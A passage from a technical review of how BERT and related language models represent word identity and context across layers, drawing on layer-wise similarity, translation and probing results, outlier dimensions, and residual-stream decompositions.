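|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
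| Similarity, English | .503 | **.513** | .505 | .510 | .505 | .484 | .402 | .390 |
| Similarity, Finnish | .445 | **.466** | .445 | .436 | .430 | .434 | .374 | .286 |
| Analogies, English | .220 | .272 | **.293** | .285 | **.293** | .261 | .199 | .229 |
| Translation, English–German | .310 | .354 | .379 | **.400** | .394 | .393 | .311 | .287 |
| Translation, English–Finnish | .309 | .339 | .360 | .367 | **.369** | .345 | .279 | .192 |
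| Translation, German–Finnish | .211 | .245 | .268 | .283 | .289 | **.303** | .288 | .236 |
| Retrieval, English–German | .059 | **.060** | .059 | **.060** | .043 | .036 | .027 | .038 |
| Retrieval, English–Finnish | .038 | **.040** | .022 | .018 | .011 | .008 | .005 | .007 |
| Retrieval, German–Finnish | .054 | **.057** | .028 | .015 | .016 | .022 | .020 | .030 |

Every peak lies between layers 1 and 5, but the gain over layer 0 varies widely. For English similarity ratings the gain is 0.010, which is smaller than the standard error of either score (roughly 0.017 for a correlation of about 0.5 over 1,888 word pairs). Testing both layers on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but the result is still weak evidence that layer 1 is better. The retrieval gains, of 0.001 to 0.003, are negligible.

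On English analogies, by contrast, the score rises by a third, from 0.220 to 0.293. Many of the 99,200 questions reuse the same words, but there are enough questions that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Translation scores rise by between 19% and 44%.

Split words probably account for part of this contrast. Similarity ratings mostly involve words that BERT keeps whole. In the analogy test, the right answer must rank above every other word in the 100,000-word vocabulary, most of which BERT splits, and a poor layer 0 vector for any of them can put a wrong word first. Finnish, which builds long words from many parts, also gains twice as much as English on similarity ratings.

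The fall in scores above layer 5 is less reliable than the rise from layer 0, because the similarity and analogy tests use raw cosines, which rogue dimensions distort far more in BERT's upper layers than at layer 0. This distortion cannot explain the rise. If anything, raw cosines understate the advantage of layers 1 to 4.

The peak also depends on the task, falling at layer 1 for similarity ratings, layers 2 and 4 for analogies, and layers 3 to 5 for translation. Vulić and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of 7,000 translation pairs in two languages using centred kernel alignment, a measure that ignores rotations of the space. By that measure, the two languages' vectors were most alike in layers 5 to 8, above the layers with the best translation scores. They concluded that the lower layers hold most of the type-level information but that no single layer holds all of it, since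 averages over several layers scored higher.

### Why a little context might help

Context-independent information is what stays the same about a word across sentences. Layers 1 to 5 seem to hold more of it than layer 0, even though the model has already begun to mix in the sentence by then. This is partly because the early layers recombine words that were split into pieces, and partly because some of what a sentence adds to a word is typical of that word.

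To see how, suppose that a word's vector in sentence j, at some layer, is

xⱼ = w + t + eⱼ

where w comes from the word's own row in the embedding table, t is what its sentences usually add, and eⱼ is peculiar to sentence j. Averaging over n sentences leaves w and t as they are and divides the average squared length of the e part by n, provided that the sentences are independent. The average of a contextualised layer therefore contains t, which layer 0 lacks. For "coast", t might reflect sea, harbours and tourism. Static embeddings such as word2vec get their information in a similar way, from the company that a word keeps across many sentences.

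The choice of sentences affects t. Vulić and colleagues' English vectors came from parliamentary debates, where "coast" is more likely to come up in discussions of fisheries policy than of beach holidays.

The formula also suggests that leftover sentence noise doesn't explain the upper layers' lower scores. At layer 6, the variance of "once" around its average is 254.2. Averaging over 100 sentences cuts this to about 2.5, roughly 1% of the squared length of the average vector. That percentage slightly understates the relative noise, since all words share part of the average vector. But if the remaining noise is this small, layer 6 scores below layer 3 on these tests either because its average vector contains less of what they measure or because raw cosine is a poor way to compare its vectors.

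Context may also matter less than depth. Vulić and colleagues ran the translation test on words fed in alone and on averages over sentences, combining layer 0 with the layers above it. When they extended the combination from layers 0 to 2 to layers 0 to 8, the mean score over ten language pairs rose from 0.306 to 0.398 for isolated words and from 0.308 to 0.406 with 100 sentences per word. Most of the gain therefore came without any sentence context and must come from BERT's own weights, which join the pieces of a word and may add stored knowledge about it.

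On retrieval, by contrast, adding higher layers to the average lowered the score for isolated words from 0.096 with layers 0 to 2 to 0.064 with all layers, but raised the score for words averaged over 100 sentences from 0.091 to 0.106. So averaging over sentences does help on some tasks, and it helps more when the upper layers are included.

At some depth, the surrounding sentence begins to affect a word's representation more than the word itself does. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied the feed-forward steps of nine models, using 407 words with several senses. They compared how much the activations overlap when two sentences share a word but not its meaning, and when they share a meaning but not the word. Sharing the word produced more overlap in every layer, but the difference shrank with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 of the total range in GPT-2 and more steeply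 in BERT. This supports the idea that the lower layers represent the word itself, though partly its form, since two senses of "bank" look alike there because they are spelled the same.

Upper layers do better relative to lower ones on tests that require the surrounding sentence. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) compares several models with human ratings of how similar a word's noun and verb uses are in meaning. People rated the two uses of "work" as very similar and those of "ring" as unrelated. The models needed some context to tell nouns from verbs. Over 138 words, their match with the human ratings improved up to about layer 4 and then stayed flat. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that the later layers of models like BERT are typically more informative on Word-in-Context, which tests whether a word has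 the same sense in two sentences.

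## The case that the information is spread over all layers

BERT's upper layers score lower than layers 1 to 5 on tests of word meaning, either because they have lost some of that information or because the tests are bad at detecting it there. Studies from 2020 and 2021 give some support to the second explanation. The upper layers' scores rise, sometimes by a lot, when researchers average a word's vectors over more sentences, read the vectors with a trained classifier or correct a weakness in cosine similarity.

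### More sentences favour later layers

Bommasani and colleagues built a table from each layer of BERT, with one fixed vector per word, and compared each table with human ratings of word pairs. To get a word's vector, they either encoded the word alone or averaged its vectors over English Wikipedia sentences that contained it. The tables covered the 2,005 words that appear in four sets of rated pairs: RG65 (65 pairs of nouns), WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 (3,500 pairs of verbs).

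The sentence counts in their results are totals for the whole vocabulary, so 100,000 sentences is about 50 per word on average, and a million is about 500. But they drew the sentences at random, so common words got many more than rare ones, and a word with no sentences got its isolated vector instead.

The table shows the best score on each test, with the layer that achieved it in brackets.

| Model and total sentences | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
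|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 10,000 | 0.517 (1) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
| BERT-base, 100,000 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| BERT-base, 500,000 | 0.726 (2) | 0.704 (1) | 0.512 (3) | 0.385 (4) |
| BERT-base, 1 million | 0.724 (1) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |
| BERT-large, 100,000 | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| BERT-large, 500,000 | 0.764 (2) | 0.728 (6) | 0.512 (6) | 0.415 (10) |
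| BERT-large, 1 million | 0.777 (2) | 0.730 (6) | 0.524 (15) | 0.428 (10) |

With 100,000 sentences, BERT-base did best in layers 0 to 3, and its scores dropped sharply after that. As the number of sentences grew, the best layer moved up or stayed the same, with one exception on RG65. The biggest shift was in 24-layer BERT-large on SimLex-999, where the best layer went from 1 to 6 and then to 15. Bommasani and colleagues' explanation is that a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence in the later layers, so those layers gain the most from averaging.

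The SimLex-999 result is weak evidence because, with 500,000 sentences, layer 6 scored 0.5116 and layer 1 scored 0.5114, and the standard error of each score is about 0.02. The verbs in SimVerb-3500 are better evidence. Also with 500,000 sentences, layer 1 scored 0.369, layer 6 scored 0.406 and layer 10 scored 0.415. But the best layer on that test was already layer 9 with 100,000 sentences, so the extra sentences hardly changed it. In BERT-base the best layer was never above layer 4. More sentences therefore help the middle layers score as well as the lower ones, and sometimes better, but the top layers don't score best on any test.

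Some of the improvement at the low end may instead come from more words having at least one sentence. With 10,000 sentences, or about five per word, many rare words probably appeared in none, so their vectors were computed from the word alone. Comparing such a vector with another word's average over sentences is likely to lower the score, especially in the upper layers, which represent isolated words poorly.

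### How averaging can change which layer wins

The variance explanation follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for the effect of measurement error on a correlation. Suppose that the value measured for a word at some layer is

x = s + e

where s is the value that an unlimited number of sentences would give, and e is the error from using only n of them. Let S be the variance of s across words, and σ² the variance of single occurrences around their word's average. The variance of the error is then σ²/n. The error is unrelated to the human ratings, so it doesn't change the covariance of x with them, but it does raise the variance of x from S to S + σ²/n. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

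score = q × √(S / (S + σ²/n))

where q is the score that the layer would reach with unlimited sentences.

In an invented example, an early layer has q = 0.50 and S/σ² = 1, so a word's occurrences vary as much around their average as the averages vary across words. A late layer would score higher with unlimited sentences per word, with q = 0.55, but it is much noisier, with S/σ² = 1/9. With ten sentences per word, the early layer scores 0.50 × √(1/1.1) = 0.477 and the late layer scores 0.55 × √(1/1.9) = 0.399.

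| Sentences per word | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.527 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.548 |

The two layers score equally at about 37 sentences. An experimenter who used ten sentences would conclude that word meaning fades with depth, but using a hundred would reverse that conclusion for the same model. Real scores come from cosines between two noisy vectors, not one number per word, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but only roughly its size.

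Leftover sentence noise seemed too small to explain layer 6's low scores in the tests by Vulić and colleagues, and the formula points the same way for layer 12. On English similarity ratings, with 100 sentences per word, layer 12 scored 0.390 against 0.513 for layer 1. Suppose that layer 12 would match layer 1 if it had no noise. The formula then gives

S / (S + σ²/100) = (0.390 / 0.513)² = 0.58

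so σ² would have to be about 73 times S. Knowing which word a vector belongs to would then explain little more than 1% of the variation among layer 12 vectors. That is hard to believe of BERT, because its training rewards a top layer that retains the input word. Noise is therefore at most part of the reason for layer 12's low score.

### Combining several layers

Vulić and colleagues got better results by averaging over layers than by using any single layer. The table compares the best single layer with averages that start at layer 0. All results use 100 sentences per word.

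| Task | Best single layer | Layers 0–2 | Layers 0–6 | Layers 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English–German | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Translation, English–Finnish | 0.369 | 0.391 | 0.484 | 0.504 |
| Translation, German–Finnish | 0.303 | 0.269 | 0.373 | 0.402 |
| Retrieval, English–German | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| Retrieval, English–Finnish | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
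| Retrieval, German–Finnish | 0.057 | 0.111 | 0.132 | 0.103 |

The average of layers 0 to 6 beats the best single layer in every row, and it more than doubles the score on two of the retrieval tasks. But on English similarity ratings, the best combination scored only 0.518, compared with 0.513 for layer 1 alone.

An average over layers can outperform every individual layer for two plausible reasons. Errors specific to one layer partly cancel, much as sentence noise does. The layers may also contain different information, so combining them captures more than any one layer does. Vulić and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that the information is spread over several layers, but their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

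The layers contribute unequally. Averaged over ten language pairs, the translation score was 0.406 with layers 0 to 8, 0.410 with layers 0 to 10 and 0.407 with all thirteen, so the top four layers add almost nothing. Vulić and colleagues also used isolated words to compare what they call the bottom six and top six layers, though the averages cover layers 0 to 6 and 6 to 12.

| Task | Layers 0–6 | Layers 6–12 |
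|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 0.561 | 0.218 |
| Translation | 0.432 | 0.230 |
| Retrieval | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Classifying relations, English | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Classifying relations, German | 0.677 | 0.658 |

Encoding words in isolation puts the upper layers at a disadvantage, which weakens the evidence in the first three rows that the upper half holds far less information about words. On English–German translation, layer 12 scored 0.104 with isolated words and 0.287 with averages over 100 sentences. For layers 0 to 2 together, the same change only raised the score from 0.390 to 0.401.

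The last two rows are for a task in which a neural classifier decides how two words are related, for example as synonyms or antonyms. The gap between the halves nearly vanishes there, and the remaining differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Even layer 12 scored 0.683 in English, above fastText's 0.660. Part of that score comes from the classifier learning which words go with which answers, since random vectors reach 0.473. But the upper layers score far higher than that, so they contain usable information about words that raw cosine similarity does not capture.

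### One coordinate can dominate the cosine

Raw cosine misses this information because of the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found in BERT and three other models. These dimensions have averages far from zero and much higher variance than the rest.

A coordinate with the same large value for every token would raise all cosines but do little to change which pairs look most alike, so a large contribution isn't necessarily harmful. The test for harm is how well the cosines computed without the largest contributor predict the original ones. In BERT, r² for this prediction fell from 0.999 at layer 0 to 0.514 at layer 3, 0.343 at layer 6 and 0.046 at layer 11, before partly recovering to 0.213 at layer 12. Deleting the top five coordinates gave almost the same figures as deleting one, so a single coordinate causes nearly all of the distortion in BERT.

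An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two synonyms both have the value 10 in the rogue coordinate, and their other coordinates contribute 50 to each vector's squared length and 30 to the dot product. Two unrelated words both have the value 20 in the rogue coordinate, and their other coordinates contribute 50 to each squared length but only 5 to the dot product.

- Synonyms: (100 + 30) / (100 + 50) = 0.87
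- Unrelated words: (400 + 5) / (400 + 50) = 0.90

The unrelated words look more alike. Without the rogue coordinate, the cosines are 0.60 and 0.10. Standardising the coordinate has a similar effect without deleting it. If the coordinate has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 across tokens, the 10s become −1 and the 20s become 1, which are ordinary values.

The rogue coordinates respond strongly to things that have little to do with word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the coordinates' values and found that full stops and the first token of the input often formed separate groups. When they set individual coordinates to zero, the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in the other models. Other researchers disagree that these coordinates are unimportant. *Anisotropy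 Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT made the model worse, but a coordinate can matter to the model and still measure word similarity poorly.

### Scores after standardisation

Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated the comparison with human ratings, on the same four sets of word pairs that Bommasani and colleagues used. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, which left 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs, and they compared the original vectors with four corrected versions:

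- standardisation of every coordinate
- subtraction of the mean vector only
- subtraction of the mean and removal of the seven directions with the most variance, a method called all-but-the-top
- replacement of each vector's values by their ranks

The original vectors matched human ratings less well in the later layers of every model. Standardisation, the most successful correction, improved the scores almost everywhere, and the later layers then matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the upper layers preserve word meaning and that a few coordinates had obscured it.

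Standardisation did not consistently help the early layers of BERT. This is expected, since the rogue coordinate has little influence there, and it means that the raw scores of layers 0 and 1 are already reasonably fair. The case for the early layers as good sources of word meaning therefore still holds after the correction, but the claim that word meaning is lost in the layers above them does not, at least for vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences.

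The correction is cheap to apply, and researchers can apply it after averaging. For a word with n occurrences xⱼ,

(1/n) Σ (xⱼ − μ)/σ = (x̄ − μ)/σ

where x̄ is the word's average vector, and μ and σ are each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the corpus. Standardising every occurrence and then averaging gives the same vector as averaging first, so earlier studies that saved only their averages could also be corrected, given the two corpus statistics.

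### Outlier dimensions in newer models

Encoders built on newer designs still have vectors whose variance is spread unevenly across directions. Before the main training run for *MoganBert-TR*, a Turkish model with ModernBERT's architecture, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) trained two trial versions for 10,000 steps each. One learned only to restore masked words, and the other spent the first quarter of its steps predicting the next word. A single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variance of the vectors in the first version and 11.9% in the second.

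The difference affected cosine similarity far more than trained classifiers. On a search test that compared averaged vectors directly, the masked-only version found a right answer in its top ten results for 9.9% of queries, compared with 26.3% for the mixed version. Linear classifiers scored 78.6 on average when trained on the masked-only vectors and 79.2 when trained on the mixed ones, a difference too small to separate from noise in single runs. These vectors represent whole texts rather than words, but Vulić and colleagues' relation task shows the same pattern in BERT. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) similarly found that neither BERT nor Llama has isotropic word vectors and that high anisotropy doesn't necessarily hurt supervised tasks.

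Unlike a rogue coordinate, a dominant direction can run across many coordinates. Standardisation can miss such a direction because it rescales coordinates one at a time. All-but-the-top removes whole directions and would be the more natural remedy, though Timkey and van Schijndel found its results sensitive to the number of directions removed.

The size of the problem varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a left-to-right model, reach about 8,000, while those of Llama-3-8B stay around 30 to 40. The number of directions needed to describe the vectors fell gradually with depth in BERT and DeBERTa, but collapsed suddenly in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where outliers accompany the collapse. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured two BabyLM models with and without standardisation. At the deepest layer, the measured effect of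 part of speech was 0.072 with standardisation and 0.074 without it in the smaller model, and 0.066 and 0.068 in the larger one. Standardisation therefore doesn't always change the result much, but the only way to know is to run the measurements both ways.

Researchers also disagree about where outliers come from. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that in language models they favour frequent tokens, which would fit the response to full stops that Timkey and van Schijndel saw. Frequency may matter less in encoders. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far each token's row in the embedding table moved around its average position during training, after the warm-up phase. In left-to-right models, the rows of frequent tokens moved less, and the correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5. In EuroBERT,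 a recent masked model, it was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter version and 0.1 for the 610-million one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's high masking rate (50%) and the balancing of languages in its training data weaken the effect.

Outliers seem to be avoidable when training a transformer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 project that replaced Adam, the usual training algorithm, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Raw cosines would compare layers more fairly in a masked model trained this way.

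### An average is not an occurrence

Bommasani and colleagues and Timkey and van Schijndel tested new static embeddings, each built from many sentences containing the word. Even a good corrected score for the average layer 11 vector of "coast" doesn't show that a single layer 11 vector of "coast" carries the same information.

In the extreme case, a top layer would discard the word and keep only a summary of the rest of the sentence. Its vectors for "coast" would contain nothing taken directly from the word, but their average over 500 sentences would still reflect the contexts in which "coast" appears, as a word2vec vector does. That average could match human ratings well. The match would show that the model understands contexts, but not whether the layer preserves words. The invented late layer is a milder case. It scores higher than the early layer with unlimited sentences (0.55 against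 0.50) but lower with one sentence (0.174 against 0.354).

Bommasani and colleagues say it is unclear what information the averaging loses and whether the resulting vectors are reliable stand-ins for the original model. They were also puzzled that BERT's averages beat GloVe so clearly (0.513 to 0.371 on SimLex-999 for BERT-base with a million sentences), since GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and BERT on about 3.3 billion. One possible explanation is that GloVe only counts nearby words, while BERT processes each sentence before the averaging. If so, the high scores reflect BERT's ability to use context at least as much as any information it has stored about the word.

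Some evidence does concern single occurrences. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity and recomputed self-similarity, a word's occurrences were consistently similar in every layer of every model, while random pairs had an average cosine of at most 0.25. This is a serious problem for the extreme case, because occurrences that had lost all trace of their word would not resemble each other so reliably. However, it shows only that a word's identity survives, not necessarily its meaning.

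The correction also doesn't overturn the finding that vectors scatter more with depth. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured variance, not cosines, and distances in BERT depend much less than cosines do on the rogue coordinate. Distances computed without the highest-variance coordinate still explain 99% of the variation in the original distances at layer 12, but only 43% at layer 11. The growing share of variance within words is therefore probably real in most layers.

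Probes on single occurrences also support the objection. *Model Internal Sleuthing* trained linear classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", from one occurrence in a sentence. In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 in the lowest layers and fell with depth in every group of models, most steeply in the encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large and DeBERTa V3). A small non-linear classifier did only slightly better. The setup may disadvantage encoders somewhat because it represents a split word by its last piece, which suits left-to-right models, whereas averaging the pieces works better in BERT.

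A more direct test would be to use one random sentence per word, standardise the vectors, and score every layer against human ratings, repeating this with many random draws to get stable scores. Vulić and colleagues used at least ten sentences per word where available, and Timkey and van Schijndel used at least 200, so their scores measure the information in a layer's averaged vectors, not in a single vector.

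## How much of the original word remains in deeper layers

BERT's upper layers could make a word's vectors vary more between sentences either by discarding the word or by keeping it and adding more context. Similarity scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but BERT's design helps because each step only adds to the running vector.

### A deep vector as a sum

Each attention or feed-forward step, together with the normalisation after it, turns a token's vector x into

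x′ = g ⊙ (x + S(x) − m) / s + b

where S(x) is the step's output, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x + S(x), g and b are vectors that the model learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The step rescales x but keeps it as a separate term. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, followed x through all 24 steps of BERT-base and wrote the vector e at the top as a sum of four terms:

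e = i + h + f + c

The term h collects the attention outputs, f the feed-forward outputs, and c the constants, such as b and m. The term i is the layer 0 vector x₀ after all the rescaling:

i = (g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ … ⊙ g₂₄) / (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₂₄) ⊙ x₀

The g vectors are the same for every token and each s is a single number, so the direction of i depends only on the word, its position and its segment. Taken by itself, i therefore identifies the word at any depth. What changes is its size relative to the rest of the sum. Mickus and colleagues measured the share of a term t as

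share of t = (e · t) / ‖e‖²

The four shares add up to 1 because the four dot products add up to e · e. On a sample of European Parliament debates, the input term dominated BERT-base's lowest layers, then shrank quickly, to 0.045 in the last layer. The feed-forward outputs made up 0.4 or more in most layers, while the attention outputs never averaged above 0.3. The constants made up as much as 0.23 in the top layers. Mickus and colleagues suggest that the shrinking input term explains why lower layers do better on tests of words out of context.

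The 0.045 covers only the direct route from the input to the top. Attention and feed-forward steps also take the running vector, which contains the word, as input, and their results go into h and f. If a feed-forward step adds something about money when the word is "bank", that counts towards f. Mickus and colleagues point out that the terms are not independent, and f is the hardest to trace back to the word. When they replaced each feed-forward step with its best linear approximation, the approximation left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

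Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used a measure that includes every route. They calculated how strongly the vector at position j in a given layer responds to a small change in each input vector, and took each input's share of the total:

contribution of input k to position j = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖ / Σₙ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₙ‖

In BERT-base, the median contribution of a token's own input to its vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so if all tokens counted equally, each would contribute about 1.7%. Even after the last layer, a token's own input contributed about six times that. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but another token contributed more in 18% of cases at layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

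Neither sensitivity to small changes nor share of the vector's length measures how much information about the original word remains. A small term can still be easy to find if nothing else in the sum overlaps with it.

### Recovering the token from one vector

For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover a token's input vector from its vector at that layer, then found the nearest input vector in the same text. At layer 12, this identified the right token 93% of the time. Comparing the vectors directly, without the map, worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse.

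The map had to pick the right token from only about 58 candidates, rather than the 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary, so 93% accuracy doesn't mean that layer 12 distinguishes "coast" from every similar word. But the texts were pairs of paraphrases, in which many words occur twice, and the map had to pick the right copy. Some of the 7% of errors are probably confusions between two copies of the same word, which wouldn't mean that the layer had lost the word.

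A map could also succeed partly by recovering the token's position, since the input vectors include it. Brunner and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3.

### The training task affects what the top layers keep

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared three training tasks using the same data, architecture and starting weights. One model learned to translate, one to predict the next word and one to restore masked words. The researchers trained these six-layer models themselves rather than using BERT.

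They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and measured the mutual information between tokens and clusters:

I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

The mutual information between a vector's cluster and the token it came from is 0 when the cluster reveals nothing about the token, and grows as the cluster narrows down the possibilities. In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from the bottom layer to the top, as one would expect, because the model has to predict a different word. The translation model lost much less. In the masked model, the information fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

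A second method gave similar results. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences of the word with 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". Then they counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

The information about the input word that returns in the top layers of a masked model is partly a prediction. In the main measurement, the input token was always the correct answer, so the measurement could not separate information kept from the input from the model's prediction. When Voita and colleagues looked only at positions where they had swapped in a random token, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the correct token rose. The top layers therefore represent the word the model predicts for that position. In ordinary text this is usually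 the word that is there, so a top-layer vector of "coast" mixes the word kept from the input with the word inferred from the sentence.

It is less clear that BERT recovers the word in the same way. Brunner and colleagues report that they could identify a smaller share of tokens in deeper layers, with no rise like the one in the six-layer model. However, they compared deep vectors with input vectors, and the vector a model builds to predict a word need not resemble that word's input vector.

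### Same word or same meaning

One can also ask whether two occurrences look alike because they share a word or because they share a meaning. The lexical contribution ratio, Ait Hou and Hwa's measure of this in feed-forward activations, also draws on sentence pairs that share both and pairs that share neither:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

where each entry is the average cosine similarity for that kind of pair.

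A ratio of 0 does not mean that the word has disappeared. Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount W to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M. Then the numerator is W − M and the denominator is W + M, so

W / (W + M) = (1 + R) / 2

If R is 0, word and meaning count equally. Ait Hou and Hwa found little interaction between the two effects, so this simple sum is a fair approximation. The table gives R for BERT and for ELECTRA, a close relative of BERT. The word's share, calculated from the formula, is in brackets. The paper numbers the layers from 0, but the table numbers them from 1, like the rest of this report.

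| Layer | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.662 (83%) | 0.686 (84%) |
| 4 | 0.471 (74%) | 0.428 (71%) |
| 7 | 0.367 (68%) | 0.250 (63%) |
| 10 | 0.225 (61%) | 0.309 (65%) |
| 11 | 0.360 (68%) | 0.381 (69%) |
| 12 | 0.209 (60%) | 0.542 (77%) |

For raw token embeddings, R is 0.778 in BERT and 0.727 in ELECTRA, so both models start reducing the word's advantage in the first layer. In BERT, the word's share then falls from 83% to 60%, apart from a brief rise at layer 11.

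ELECTRA's ratio is lowest at layer 7 and then more than doubles, probably because of its training task. A small helper model replaces some of the words in a text, and ELECTRA has to decide whether each word is the original. Its top layer therefore has to judge the word that is present, whereas BERT's top layer has to predict the word that should be there. Ait Hou and Hwa did not test this explanation, but it agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that how much of the input token survives depends on the task.

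These activations come from inside the feed-forward steps, so the percentages don't transfer directly to the layer vectors that most studies use. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, removing 20 directions, at most 1% of all directions, closed 37% to 51% of the gap between the effect of sharing a word and the effect of sharing a meaning. Much of what those models encode about word form therefore lies in a small part of the space.

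### Where context enters

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, measured how much information from context the layers gain. They used Wikipedia text in which each marked word is labelled with one of 34 semantic classes. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in one sentence and a food in another. For every layer of BERT-base, they trained small neural classifiers to predict the class from the word's vector in that sentence. They number the first transformer layer 0, so their layer numbers are increased by one here.

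F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose with depth to almost 0.85. The largest gains came early, as going from layer 1 to layer 2 added 4 percentage points, while the top two layers added very little. Most of the benefit came from a few words on either side of the target. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues replaced BERT's processing with an average of the embedding rows of all the tokens in the sentence. That average scored slightly higher than layer 1 but 0.16 lower than layer 12.

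Context therefore enters fastest in the layers where the word's own share falls fastest. The small gain in the top layers also fits Voita and colleagues' masked model, in which the last two layers shifted to predicting the token. Zhao and colleagues cite that result as a possible explanation for their own.

They also trained classifiers to predict all the classes a word can have from one averaged vector per word. The rows of BERT's embedding table did about as well as GloVe and fastText, and averages from layer 11 did best. This is more evidence that a trained classifier can find general information about a word near the top of BERT, at least after averaging over up to 100 sentences. The task probably puts the embedding table at a disadvantage, because BERT splits many of the rarer words in Wikipedia into subwords.

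### Words that act differently as nouns and verbs

Some of what context adds is general, and some is particular to one word. In *Everyone Was Right*, the researchers separated the two for words such as "walk" that occur both as nouns and as verbs. They averaged each word's vectors in each role and split the average into four parts:

average(word, class) = overall mean + word part + class part + interaction

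The word part is what "walk" has in common across both roles, and the class part is what all verbs have in common. The interaction is whatever is left over, such as a feature of "walk" as a verb that follows neither from "walk" nor from being a verb. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose "walk" averages 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "ring" averages 3 in both roles. The overall mean is 5, the word part of "walk" is 2 and the class part of verbs is 1. These add up to 8, and "walk" as a verb averages 9, so the interaction is 1.

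The models came from two families, Pythia and a version of OPT trained on a small, child-scale body of text. The interaction's share of these averages grew from between 0.0009 and 0.0088 at layer 0 to between 0.0455 and 0.2449 at the deepest layer. The word part was still the largest, at 0.657 to 0.846 for nouns versus verbs and 0.828 to 0.904 for subjects versus objects.

Those figures exclude differences between uses of a word in the same role. When these are included, the word part accounts for only 19% to 38% of the variation between tokens, and the particular context accounts for 56% to 72%. The same representations can therefore look mostly lexical or mostly contextual, depending on whether one averages over sentences first.

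All six models read from left to right, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for BERT. The near-zero interaction at layer 0 carries over, because BERT's layer 0 also has no access to the surrounding words. The growth with depth probably does too, since BERT's attention also adds information from the rest of the sentence at each layer. This growth may start sooner in BERT, which can use the words after "walk" as well as those before it. The word part at the top could be larger or smaller in BERT, though Voita and colleagues' results suggest larger, because their next-word model lost the current token and their masked model recovered it.

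### Some words take in more context than others

Averages over a whole vocabulary hide large differences between words. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, estimated how much information a word has before any context. They inserted 800 words into 150 questions, such as one about gender, and measured how far each word shifted the model's answers from the average over all 800 words. Names of famous people shifted the answers a lot, and words with less specific meanings shifted them less.

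Cho and colleagues also put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors. The vectors of words with little information of their own varied most between sentences, while those of more informative words stayed relatively stable. They conclude that context flows mainly from informative words to uninformative ones, so "he" takes in more from "Newton" than "Newton" does from "he". The flow is also selective, since a male name changes the vector of "he" more than that of "she".

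This helps explain Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors of "the", "of" and "to" are among those that vary most with context. Context adds more to "of" than to "Newton", so a deep-layer vector of "of" is likely to hold less information about the word itself.

Cho and colleagues tested ten models, including BERT-base, but their main results are for Llama 3.2-1B, a left-to-right model, and masked models may behave differently. Voita and colleagues found that frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in every layer of their translation and next-word models. In their masked model, though, rare tokens seemed to need more change in the step from context back to word identity.

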